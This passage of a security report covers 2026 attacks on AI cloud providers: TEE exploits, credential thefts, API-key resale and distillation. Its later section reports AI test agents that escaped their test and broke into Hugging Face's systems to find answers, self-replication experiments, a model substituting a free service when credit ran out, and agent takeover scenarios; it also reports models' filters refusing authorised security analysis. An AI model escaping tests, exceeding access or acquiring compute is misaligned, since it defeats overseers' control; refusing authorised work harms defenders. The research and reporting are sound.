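In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that doesn't require anyone to enter the building. It starts from malicious UEFI firmware, which a technician or an earlier tenant might have left on the server. The firmware skips two steps that should lock the processor's memory routing during start-up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the host can then read and change everything in a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation, and the attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

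AMD issued firmware updates because this is within its threat model. Customers can normally refuse a processor whose attestation reports old firmware, so the updates are useful even if the host would rather not install them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. This weakens the defence for those processors, because an attacker who has the secret can presumably make an outdated chip look fully updated.

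Both attacks target AMD processors. A developer could avoid them by choosing Intel, but Intel's TDX has fared worse against DDRop. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, targeted models directly by inferring their weights from patterns in encrypted data.

### NEAR AI's breach

An attacker can get around a TEE by exploiting a flaw in the software running inside it. NEAR AI sells inference on open models that run in TEEs, so that customers don't have to trust the company with their prompts. In November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served the models, and ran code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on 8 November the intruder could have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

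The intruder also went further into NEAR AI's systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users, plus the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system that had never run in a TEE. Two customers' access keys were visible in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored private chats or uploaded files.

Miller, who reviews such systems as a volunteer, traces the break-in to two mistakes. NEAR AI hadn't set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, one of which could run code. A proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, was the only protection between those functions and the internet, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

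The attestation correctly showed throughout that the server was running the published software in the published configuration, but that software was vulnerable. Anyone could inspect the configuration, and reviewers at the company teemoon had noted the missing password in August. They missed the function that ran code and the bug in the proxy.

If the model had been a frontier developer's secret one, the same kind of flaw would probably have let the intruder read the weights too, since the program that serves a model needs access to them. A limit on outgoing data would still have slowed the theft. Developers should also keep the software inside the TEE as small as they can, which is hard when an inference server depends on large libraries that change every week.

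Other providers made different mistakes. Phala, which also specialises in TEE-based inference, had a breach on a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At Venice, a reseller, the key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so an insider could have replaced it with their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed this.

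Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these three services share, and of no bug bounty that covers them. Larger developers can afford better reviews, but their customers and the neocloud would still need to see the code, or trust someone who has, before they could learn much from an attestation.

### Signed checkpoints and reproducible builds

A developer also needs to know that nobody has changed the model. It can sign a fingerprint of each finished checkpoint with a private key. The server then recalculates the fingerprint and refuses to load the file if it doesn't match the signed one. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* combines this with encryption, so that the file stays unreadable until it reaches a TEE that has passed attestation. The signing key should stay off the rented cluster, because an intruder who can use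 it can sign an altered checkpoint.

Reproducible builds do a similar job for programs. Attestation gives the customer a fingerprint of the running program, which is useful only if the customer knows which source code the program was built from. If the build process always produces an identical program from the same source, the developer, the provider and an outside auditor can each build it and compare results. If an attacker had compromised one of the build systems to alter the program, its result would not match the others.

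| Tampering | Signed checkpoint | Reproducible build with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a stored checkpoint | Detects it | Misses it |
| Someone replaces the inference program | Misses it | Detects it |
| One party's build system adds malicious code | Misses it | Detects it if another party builds separately |
| Every party downloads the same malicious package | Misses it | Misses it |
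| Someone loads an old, flawed version | Misses it unless the server checks versions | Misses it unless the key server rejects old versions |
| An attacker exploits a bug in the approved program | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone poisons the training data | Misses it | Misses it |

The malicious LiteLLM release belongs in the fourth row, because if everyone had built their software with it, all the results would have matched. Old versions are easy to overlook because their signatures remain valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired program with a known flaw, let it pass attestation, and then exploit the flaw to get at the weights. The developer therefore has to withdraw the old program's permission to request keys as soon as a new one replaces it.

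Tampering during training is the hardest to catch. If an intruder has altered the data or the training code on a rented cluster, the developer will sign the resulting checkpoint like any other. Signed records of the data and code help detect such changes, and the developer can repeat short stretches of the run on another provider's machines to compare the results. But large GPU jobs rarely produce identical results twice, so a small, deliberate change could pass for ordinary variation.

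## Reported breaches of AI clouds

Wiz counted at least 14 companies that host or support AI developers' work and reported security incidents between early October and early November 2026. Most are developer platforms, where programmers build and run applications, and one, Fireworks AI, is an inference provider. None is clearly a neocloud, though at least two give customers access to rented GPUs. The attackers mostly took passwords and access keys, but at Fireworks they also took customers' datasets and unfinished models. In one of Fireworks' two breaches, the intruder got in through the company that hosted some of Fireworks' machines.

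### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and helps them adapt the models to their own data. According to a funding announcement from OTPP, a Canadian pension fund, Fireworks offers more than 200 models and plans closer partnerships with cloud companies.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone had used internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. The intruder read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which customers run to test models. A program receives these variables when it starts, and customers often keep passwords and API keys in them. An API key identifies a paying customer to another service, so anyone who has it can use that service at the customer's expense. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola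 de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

Fireworks hired the security company Palo Alto Networks to investigate. In an updated bulletin on 9 November, Fireworks said the early October breach had also exposed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

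The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Claims Journal carries a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed source says the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

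None of these reports names the cloud provider, so it could be a neocloud, a hyperscaler or a small hosting company. They also don't explain how the attackers got from the provider to Fireworks' machines. They could have used a stolen support login, a flaw in the provider's control plane or an open BMC, and each would need a different defence. Even so, this is the clearest case in the 2026 record of attackers reaching an AI company through its host. It also shows that development machines can hold real customer data.

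The press accounts differ on which breach exposed the models and datasets. Bloomberg reports that the first breach exposed them, Greig seems to place the datasets in the second breach, and 杨 gives a single list for both breaches. Bloomberg is probably right, because it links the quoted words to the investigation of the early October breach. But the files taken on 24 October may have included other datasets or models.

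The stolen models were unfinished and belonged to a few customers. They were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download, since Fireworks specialises in open models. They would be worth far less to a thief than a frontier developer's weights, though they might reveal something about the customers' training data.

### What Fireworks' customers lost

| Customer | First known notice | What attackers obtained | Likely breach |
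|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 9 October | Personal details of nearly 150,000 drivers | First |
| Notion | 2 November | Chat transcripts from under 1% of workspaces | Second |
| Cursor | Before 30 October, when it told its own customers | An access key, then credentials for publishing software | Unclear |

Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* reports that Uber heard from Fireworks on 9 October, two weeks before the second breach, and immediately cut its data connections. If that date is right, the Russian business site Инк is wrong to link Uber's loss, along with those of the other two companies, to the intrusion of 23 and 24 October. Uber's investigation then found that someone had used the compromised credentials to reach its data, which also fits the first breach. The stolen information included driver's licence numbers.

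Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant so that companies could see how their staff used it. Fireworks told Notion about the second breach on 2 November, nine days after it happened. The developers at first believed that it affected only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might be involved, and the list of affected data was not final until 8 November, 15 days after the breach.

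*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the transcripts couldn't be linked to a particular customer. But they still contained whatever people had typed, so someone who had pasted a password into the chat would need to change it.

The damage spread further at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. According to Инк, the attacker obtained a key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, and found other credentials in the information that the key gave access to. The attacker then used those credentials to publish a malicious software extension, putting at risk people who had no dealings with Fireworks. Cursor found and blocked the last of the activity on 1 November.

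Fireworks says that its inference service keeps no prompts or answers by default, and it found no evidence that live inference traffic had leaked. Notion's transcripts leaked anyway, probably because Fireworks had stored them for the classification jobs. Customers could easily misunderstand the promise. EconoTimes' *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* reports that a separate account-wide setting, which blocks jobs that need stored files, is off by default and doesn't delete files that customers uploaded earlier. Nanos and colleagues report that some other providers promised zero data retention but weren't applying it, and that OpenRouter delisted 125 endpoints that had been advertised as applying it.

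After the second breach, Fireworks replaced credentials, temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment.

### Login keys at Nvidia Brev

An intruder had access to Brev, Nvidia's developer platform for working on cloud machines, from 4 to 20 October. Nvidia warned customers that the intruder might have obtained the SSH keys that Brev had set up for their virtual machines. Nvidia has replaced the keys and says it found no evidence of misuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*.

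A thief with such a key can log in to the machine as its owner or as Brev. A hypervisor doesn't help against someone with a valid login. Replacing the key stops new logins with the old one, but doesn't remove a second account the intruder has created or a program they have installed.

Nvidia hasn't explained how the intruder got in, or whether they reached customers' data or workloads. If an intruder had used one of the keys during those 16 days, the login would probably have looked normal. A customer who wants to be sure would have to rebuild the machine from a clean image and change every credential stored on it.

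### Fourteen companies in about a month

Wiz published its first list, of nine companies, on 30 October in the post *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), and added five more companies over the next few days. A dash in the table means that neither Wiz nor the press accounts used here give a cause.

| Company | Type | Date | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Inference provider | 6 October | Misuse of internal credentials |
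| Andromeda | Unclear | 9 October | — |
| Zeabur | Developer platform | 14 October | Access to credentials |
| Lightning AI | Developer platform, also rents out GPUs | 15 October | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | Developer platform | 16–17 October | An old internal system |
| Railway | Developer platform | 20 October | A flaw in its build system's permissions |
| Warp | Developer platform | 23 October | An outside supplier |
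| CommandCode | Developer platform | 28 October | — |
| Northflank | Developer platform | 30 October | — |
| Nvidia Brev | Developer platform | 4–20 October | — |
| Chainstack | Blockchain infrastructure provider | 26–31 October | An exposed dashboard with its default password |
| Trigger.dev | Developer platform | 1 November | — |
| kernel.sh | Developer platform | Early November | — |
| Blacksmith | Developer platform | 5 November | — |

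Apart from Brev, Lightning AI is the company on the list that most resembles a neocloud. It makes software for training models and also rents out GPUs. Read and McCarthy report that Lightning traced its incident to stolen credentials, and that an earlier supply-chain attack had also affected the company. They don't report that the intruder reached customers' GPU machines. RunPod, which rents out GPUs, would be a better example, but the claim that attackers had breached it came from social media and was unconfirmed when Infobae reported it.

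Every public report that Wiz reviewed described intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. These variables are hard to protect because the platform has to pass them to the customer's program in readable form. Wiz found no vulnerability common to the attacks and not enough evidence to blame one group for all of them.

Some of the failures were basic. Chainstack had put a Grafana dashboard on the public internet for testing without changing the default administrator password. The attacker got in on 26 October, found machine credentials, and reached the production environment three days later. Chainstack noticed on 31 October, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026). The ClusterMAX testers found a different Grafana flaw, but in both cases the monitoring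 tool gave outsiders more access than its operator intended.

Zeabur is closing because of its breach. After an alert from Wiz, Northflank told customers to assume that every environment variable was compromised and to replace all their credentials.

October was unusually bad, but similar breaches had occurred earlier in the year. In April, intruders read environment variables at the web-hosting platform Vercel. The company first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found more when it searched its logs more widely (Vercel, 2026). In May, according to Paganini (2026), Braintrust, whose software helps companies monitor their AI applications, warned customers to replace their model keys after a break-in to one of its Amazon cloud accounts. In July, an intruder accessed several internal credentials and a limited set of datasets at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

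### How thieves used two stolen keys

Wiz could track two of the stolen keys after the thefts. Both gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from many companies. The keys belonged to different companies, and one of the breached platforms, which Wiz doesn't name, had previously used both heavily.

Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request from a home internet address, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys stolen from several organisations. The request failed with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then succeeded with Opus 5.5. Over the next few days, a small program checked both keys between 14 and 120 times a day, presumably to confirm that they still worked.

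| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before heavy use | 4 days | 7 days |
| Length of heavy use | 30 hours | 13 hours |
| Requests | About 800,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Successful requests | About 90% | Over 1 million |

Use of the two keys generated more than $100,000 in charges at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful request. The thief got past Amazon's rate limits on the first key by spreading requests across regions, which the key's settings allowed. Amazon throttled only about 6% of the requests. A tighter policy would have helped, as would a spending limit that cut off the key. The second key had restrictions, but they didn't prevent heavy use.

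The delay gives victims time to replace their keys. Both companies could have avoided nearly all the cost by doing so within four days, but only if the platform had discovered the theft and told them in time. Fireworks took three days to publish its first bulletin. Customers can also watch for the low-volume tests themselves, though 14 requests a day are easy to miss on a key that normally handles thousands.

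Two cases are too few to say how thieves usually behave. Wiz describes them as exemplary and has a commercial interest in dramatic examples. But the request logs are better evidence than most of the loss figures in circulation. For example, a claim that thieves took about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored at Railway comes only from social media.

### Resale and model copying

Security companies call this kind of theft LLMJacking, after large language models (LLMs). Google and its incident-response company Mandiant describe a market in which one group breaks into companies and takes keys, and another pools the stolen access and sells subscriptions to it (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *The Rise of LLMJacking*, 2026). Some victims' bills exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some reached $1 million before the victim cut off access (summarised in Help Net Security, *Stolen AI access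 leaves companies with cloud bills*, 2026).

One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief supplying Jet Night used nearly $1 million worth of tokens from one victim in under eight hours, about what 16,000 subscribers would pay in a month. Google concludes that the service could be profitable only with stolen keys. The price seems to support this, as do the outages Jet Night announced on Telegram, which probably happened after victims revoked their keys. A reseller that keeps losing keys needs a steady supply of new ones, and a platform that stores keys for thousands of customers is a good source.

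Some thieves use the stolen access themselves. Amazon found one operation that used stolen keys to run the AI models that searched for more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

Another possible motive is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Frontier developers try to block customers who appear to be doing this. In their November article, Nanos and colleagues argue that Anthropic's efforts against distillation have led attackers to target neoclouds and inference providers. The likely mechanism is that companies unable to get or keep an account send their questions through somebody else's, where they mix with legitimate traffic.

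There is some evidence that stolen keys are used for distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode both attributed their breaches to attempted distillation, and Read and McCarthy say that distillation adds to the demand for stolen keys. About three-quarters of the successful requests on the first key that Wiz traced went to Anthropic's Opus models, but ordinary subscribers to a resale service would also want the best models. Investigators would need to see the prompts to tell distillation from resale. Millions of systematic questions across many subjects would suggest distillation, while a mix of coding tasks and chat would suggest resale.

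Resale is the better-documented motive. Fireworks believes its attackers wanted to sell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that wants to copy a model could buy access from a reseller without breaking in itself. Neither explains why anyone would take unfinished models or drivers' personal details. The attackers may have copied whatever they could reach and decided later what was worth selling.

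Anthropic's measures would also better explain attacks on platforms that store many customers' keys than attacks on neoclouds. A neocloud holds such keys if it runs tenants' Kubernetes clusters or sells inference. But a bare-metal site that hosts one frontier developer holds little of value to a reseller, apart from the GPUs and whatever the developer keeps there.

### Thefts that might never become public

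None of these breach reports describes a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights from a neocloud. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals, who broke into many AI companies in 2026 and mostly stole keys and customer data. It is little evidence about the threat from states, which RAND considers the most dangerous weight thieves.

Weight theft is much harder to notice than key theft. The owner of a stolen API key eventually sees the charges, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place and causes no immediate financial loss. Unless someone notices the outgoing traffic or an unusual login, the first sign might be a rival's model that behaves suspiciously like the developer's own. The thieves who used Bedrock generated conspicuous activity because their business required it, while a state would have good reason to copy the weights once and leave.

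Even companies with strong security teams can miss part of an intrusion. In October, a startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, a summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic disputed parts of the account, saying that Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and that Anthropic had ended the access the same day. But Anthropic's monitoring had detected only some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. The account doesn't mention model weights, and Anthropic presumably watches the systems that hold them more closely.

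Whether a company discloses a breach depends largely on what the attacker took. Uber filed breach notices covering drivers' licence data in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island, which is how we know that 7,870 drivers were affected in those states. Model weights aren't personal data, so stealing them wouldn't trigger such a notice. Listed companies must tell investors about events that are material to their business, but they have some room to judge what is material, and many neoclouds and AI companies aren't listed. California also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", but the report goes to a state office rather than the public.

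A breach may also be less likely to become public when it affects fewer customers. Much of what we know about the Fireworks breaches comes from Uber, Notion and Cursor, which had to warn their own users. If an intruder broke into a site that a neocloud had rented to a single frontier developer, perhaps only those two companies would know. The neocloud would have reason to keep quiet to protect its other contracts, and the developer would have reason to avoid revealing a weakness before fixing it.

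The lack of publicly reported weight thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose developers noticed one in five thefts within a year and half of those became public. Each theft would then have a one-in-ten chance of being publicly reported, and three thefts would all go unreported about 73% of the time. These rates are invented, and the true ones could be higher for thefts by criminals and, judging by what RAND's interviewees said about secret operations, much lower for thefts by states.

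## AI agents as attackers

In early September 2026, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote on X that neoclouds have "limited cybersecurity". He predicted that the next time AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) successfully escape control, they will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Asianet Newsable quotes the post and lists protections that CoreWeave and Nebius advertise, but that isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

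The case for his claim is stronger than the post suggests. An AI system acting on its own needs GPUs to run on, and few servers on the internet have enough of them. A neocloud has thousands of similar machines in one place, and its control plane can start jobs on all of them. Auditors have found weak tenant isolation at some providers. Strangers also routinely run huge jobs on neoclouds without explaining them.

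To take over a neocloud, an agent would have to break in, obtain a model's weights, start copies of the model, avoid detection, and keep control of the machines once somebody noticed. There is good evidence that agents can break into poorly defended systems and start copies of small models, but hardly any that they could keep control of a neocloud's machines.

### Getting in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. Along the way they used an environment on Modal, a cloud platform for AI work, that a customer had left open to anyone. Modal's technology chief said the platform "was not compromised in any way", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that the agents had entered with exposed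 credentials. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only looked at the other two, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*.

The agents did not take over a neocloud, and nobody has reported that they copied their own weights. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classifies breaking out of a test and breaking into other systems as having already happened, and full escape as hypothetical. If Modal's account is right, its barriers held, but it still hosted part of an attack because a customer had made a mistake. Even perfect tenant isolation would not stop a neocloud's customers from making such mistakes.

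The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can attack simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder. In results from May 2026, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

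In these tests the model starts inside the network but without credentials. AISI noted in July that the networks also have no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore apply more to an unmonitored neocloud than to one with a good security team. In the same update, AISI found that open models had narrowed their lag behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it couldn't say whether they would match the latest jump.

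Many security practitioners see the July incident as a failure to take basic precautions rather than a sign of a new level of AI skill. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) partly agrees, arguing that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. This criticism of OpenAI is reasonable, but it offers neoclouds little reassurance. If agents can get in through ordinary mistakes, a provider with two-year-old software is exposed even to agents no better than a competent human intruder.

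### Obtaining weights and starting copies

The most direct test of copying comes from the research group Palisade. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a test server with GPUs, install a working copy of a model there, and check that it answered. A selection of the results shows how quickly the success rate rose:

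| Model | Weights it installed | Working copies, excluding runs where the model refused | Rate | Rate including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
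| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Qwen is a family of open models, so anyone can download the weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights, and the researchers gave them Qwen's to install. Opus 4.6 therefore installed a weaker model rather than a copy of itself, and that model would probably do worse at making the next copy.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers had rented the machines from three GPU clouds and put the vulnerable software on three of the machines. The demonstration shows that copies of the model run well on ordinary rented hardware, but it didn't test the clouds' defences.

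The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login credentials that the flawed web application exposed. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and exploit. One successful break-in at a neocloud could give an agent thousands of GPU servers.

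A population of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one working successor before somebody shuts it down. When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked a second server, 9% of runs succeeded, so each copy would need about 12 attempts, or half a day at an hour per attempt. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that there are enough vulnerable servers. The second condition was guaranteed in the experiment but wouldn't be on the internet.

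Frontier models are harder to copy because they need many more GPUs and the developer guards their weights, possibly by limiting outgoing data. That limit doesn't stop an agent from using an open model instead, because the agent downloads those weights from outside. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose to download open weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it.

An agent that could rent GPUs like any other customer might not need to break in. AISI tests the skills for this with *RepliBench*, a set of tasks that includes buying computing power, passing identity checks and keeping copies running. In the first results, from 2025, models could rent cloud machines and copy out weights protected by simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The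 best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI still judged models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It tests each skill separately in a closed environment, with simulated cloud and payment companies where possible, and says a model could pass every task and still fail to replicate. The scores also predate Opus 4.6, which did best in Palisade's experiment, so models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

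An agent also needs a reason to acquire more machines. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. The July agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. But more computing power helps with almost any task, and developers usually limit how much a model gets. Discussing a 2026 report by the testing organisation METR, Robert Wiblin describes how Opus 4.6 found that an account it had permission to use was out of credit, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent could seize a data centre for the same reason, though that would be a much bigger step than using a free service.

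### Staying hidden and keeping the machines

OpenAI's agents began their escape around 9 July, but OpenAI's staff didn't connect the intrusion to their own tests until the weekend of 18 July. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion by then. The language models it uses to sort security alerts had linked several weak signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents left more than 17,000 recorded events, and that much activity should make an intruder easier to find if someone is monitoring it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

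Copies of an AI agent would be hard to notice at a neocloud, because starting an inference server and moving a hundred gigabytes of weights are both normal there. But when GPUs are sold out, an agent has to take machines from customers, who will complain that their jobs have stopped. It could avoid this by taking GPUs that customers pay for but don't use. Nanos and colleagues report many idle GPUs in the monitoring data that one provider exposed to the ClusterMAX testers. A tenant might not notice for days that an agent was using them.

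Keeping control of the machines after being discovered looks much harder for an agent. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) lists evading shutdown among the things such an agent would need to do, but no reported incident shows an agent doing it against a determined operator. Hugging Face removed its intruders by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Altered firmware might survive a rebuild, but a neocloud can also cut power to the machines, since it would know where they all are. It might hesitate to do so because that would stop its customers' training runs.

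For this reason, a neocloud may be a better place to steal computing power than to hide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September of nearly the opposite danger, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A botnet has no single owner who can switch it off, but most of its computers would be too weak to run a frontier model. An agent could combine the two approaches by using a neocloud for a weekend to break into as many other systems as possible.

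### Whether AI has changed the rate of attack

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on neoclouds before and after capable AI agents appeared. The closest substitute is the number of newly published vulnerabilities, but the main counts of these disagree.

The August count by Nanos and colleagues showed no clear rise in vulnerabilities in the software they use for testing, and no statistically significant change in most other series. The Linux kernel, for example, was heading for a record in August, but its June total was close to the long-run median. The exception was Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to find flaws in their software. The number of vulnerabilities published by members rose significantly from a year earlier, relative to similar organisations outside the project. Nanos and colleagues trust the calculation but are cautious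 about the result, because members gain publicity by reporting many fixes and because anyone who runs enough tests will eventually get a significant result by chance.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, found a much bigger rise. It counted only high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 large software and hardware makers and open-source projects. These makers and projects published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490. Both findings can be true because SemiAnalysis looked closely at a few programs that GPU clouds use, while Epoch's list includes many companies with the money and early access to search their own code with AI. Epoch notes that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the increase.

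By 30 November, Nanos and colleagues were writing of "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity", and rising vulnerability counts were among their concerns. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had also raised its 2026 forecast to 66,000 vulnerabilities, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

These counts measure discovery, mostly by people who want to fix the flaws. More discoveries are good for a provider that installs fixes within days. If a provider updates only monthly, attackers can also use each published fix to locate the flaw, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. AI help is still uneven, though. The ClusterMAX testers found that the best closed models refused to help demonstrate known flaws, even when the provider had authorised the work. The testers wrote most of the code by hand or with open models, one of which sometimes produced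 code that didn't work.

The autumn breach reports are closer to evidence about attacks. Railway and Chainstack, two of the companies in Wiz's count of October breaches, both reported that their intruders had used AI agents:

- At Railway, the intruders used agents to search for weaknesses and try different ways in while engineers tried to close them, a contest that lasted about 26 hours. They ran up about $740,000 in fraudulent charges for AI services with stolen credentials, according to the Russian business site Inc. Russia.
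- Chainstack named the agent software its intruder had used, ARTEX, according to The Block. Since the way in was a default password, a person working by hand could probably have done the same.

The two reports are specific enough to believe that criminals now use agents in real break-ins, although a company that has just lost its customers' secrets has some reason to describe the attacker as unusually advanced. Neither report shows how many attacks would have happened without agents. There is also no sign that the agents chose these targets themselves, so the cases support a warning that agents can make criminals faster better than they support Sutskever's prediction.

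### What a provider could watch for

A provider can look for stolen computing time without knowing whether a person or an agent is stealing it.

| What to watch | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs and the accounts that start them | A sudden inference server on a training cluster, or a job from a dormant account | A thief who copies the tenant's usual pattern |
| GPU activity and power use, compared with billing | Machines working for nobody who pays | A hijacked tenant's account, because the tenant gets the bill |
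| Customers' identities and payments | Rentals under a false name or with a stolen card | An agent with a willing human helper |
| Outbound traffic | Weights leaving, scans of other networks, contact with new addresses | An open model that arrives from outside |

Comparing power use with billing may be the most useful of these, because an intruder who has taken over the control plane can falsify its job records, but the power meters belong to a separate system, often the landlord's. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts when busy and far less when idle, so it should be easy to check whether a rack that the records show as idle is actually running jobs.

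Slower performance can also reveal the theft of computing power. In December 2025, attackers hijacked a small number of customers' programs on Railway, and the extra load slowed fewer than 10% of the platform's workloads (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025, *Incident Report*). The attackers were mining cryptocurrency, according to Plushcap's summary of the *Incident Report*. On a bare-metal server, only the tenant who rents it would feel the slowdown.

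False alarms limit how much a provider can automate its response to abuse. In February 2026, a new anti-abuse rule at Railway stopped legitimate customers' programs, including databases. It affected under 3% of the company's fleet, according to a later *Incident Report* (Over, 2026). Suppose a neocloud starts 10,000 jobs a day, and a rule wrongly flags one in 1,000. If thieves start one job a month, staff will see about 300 false alarms for each real one. Staff could review the ten alerts a day, but automatically stopping every flagged job would drive customers away.

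Staff also need an AI model they can use to investigate attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. A neocloud should find this easier than most companies because it already has the GPUs. However, it would have to set up the model before an attack and keep it outside any cluster that staff might need to investigate.

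On a bare-metal site rented to a frontier developer, the provider can see power, temperature and traffic but usually not the jobs, which the developer has to monitor itself. The developer's own AI agents may already have permission to run there, so the first sign of an attack by one of them could be a training job that uses more machines than anyone assigned to it.

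## Contracts, audits and laws

A contract between a developer and its neocloud legally binds each to its share of the work and sets out who pays if either fails. Auditors and governments check some of these duties, but few examine settings like those that failed in the ClusterMAX tests.

### Who answers for which layer

Cloud companies call this division shared responsibility. For bare metal, Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* (2026) lists the operating system, GPU drivers, data and model weights as the customer's responsibility. This is the usual split, although Cisco sells products for the customer's half, and its comparison of cloud types lists neoclouds' own security as "minimal" and suggests contacting Cisco.

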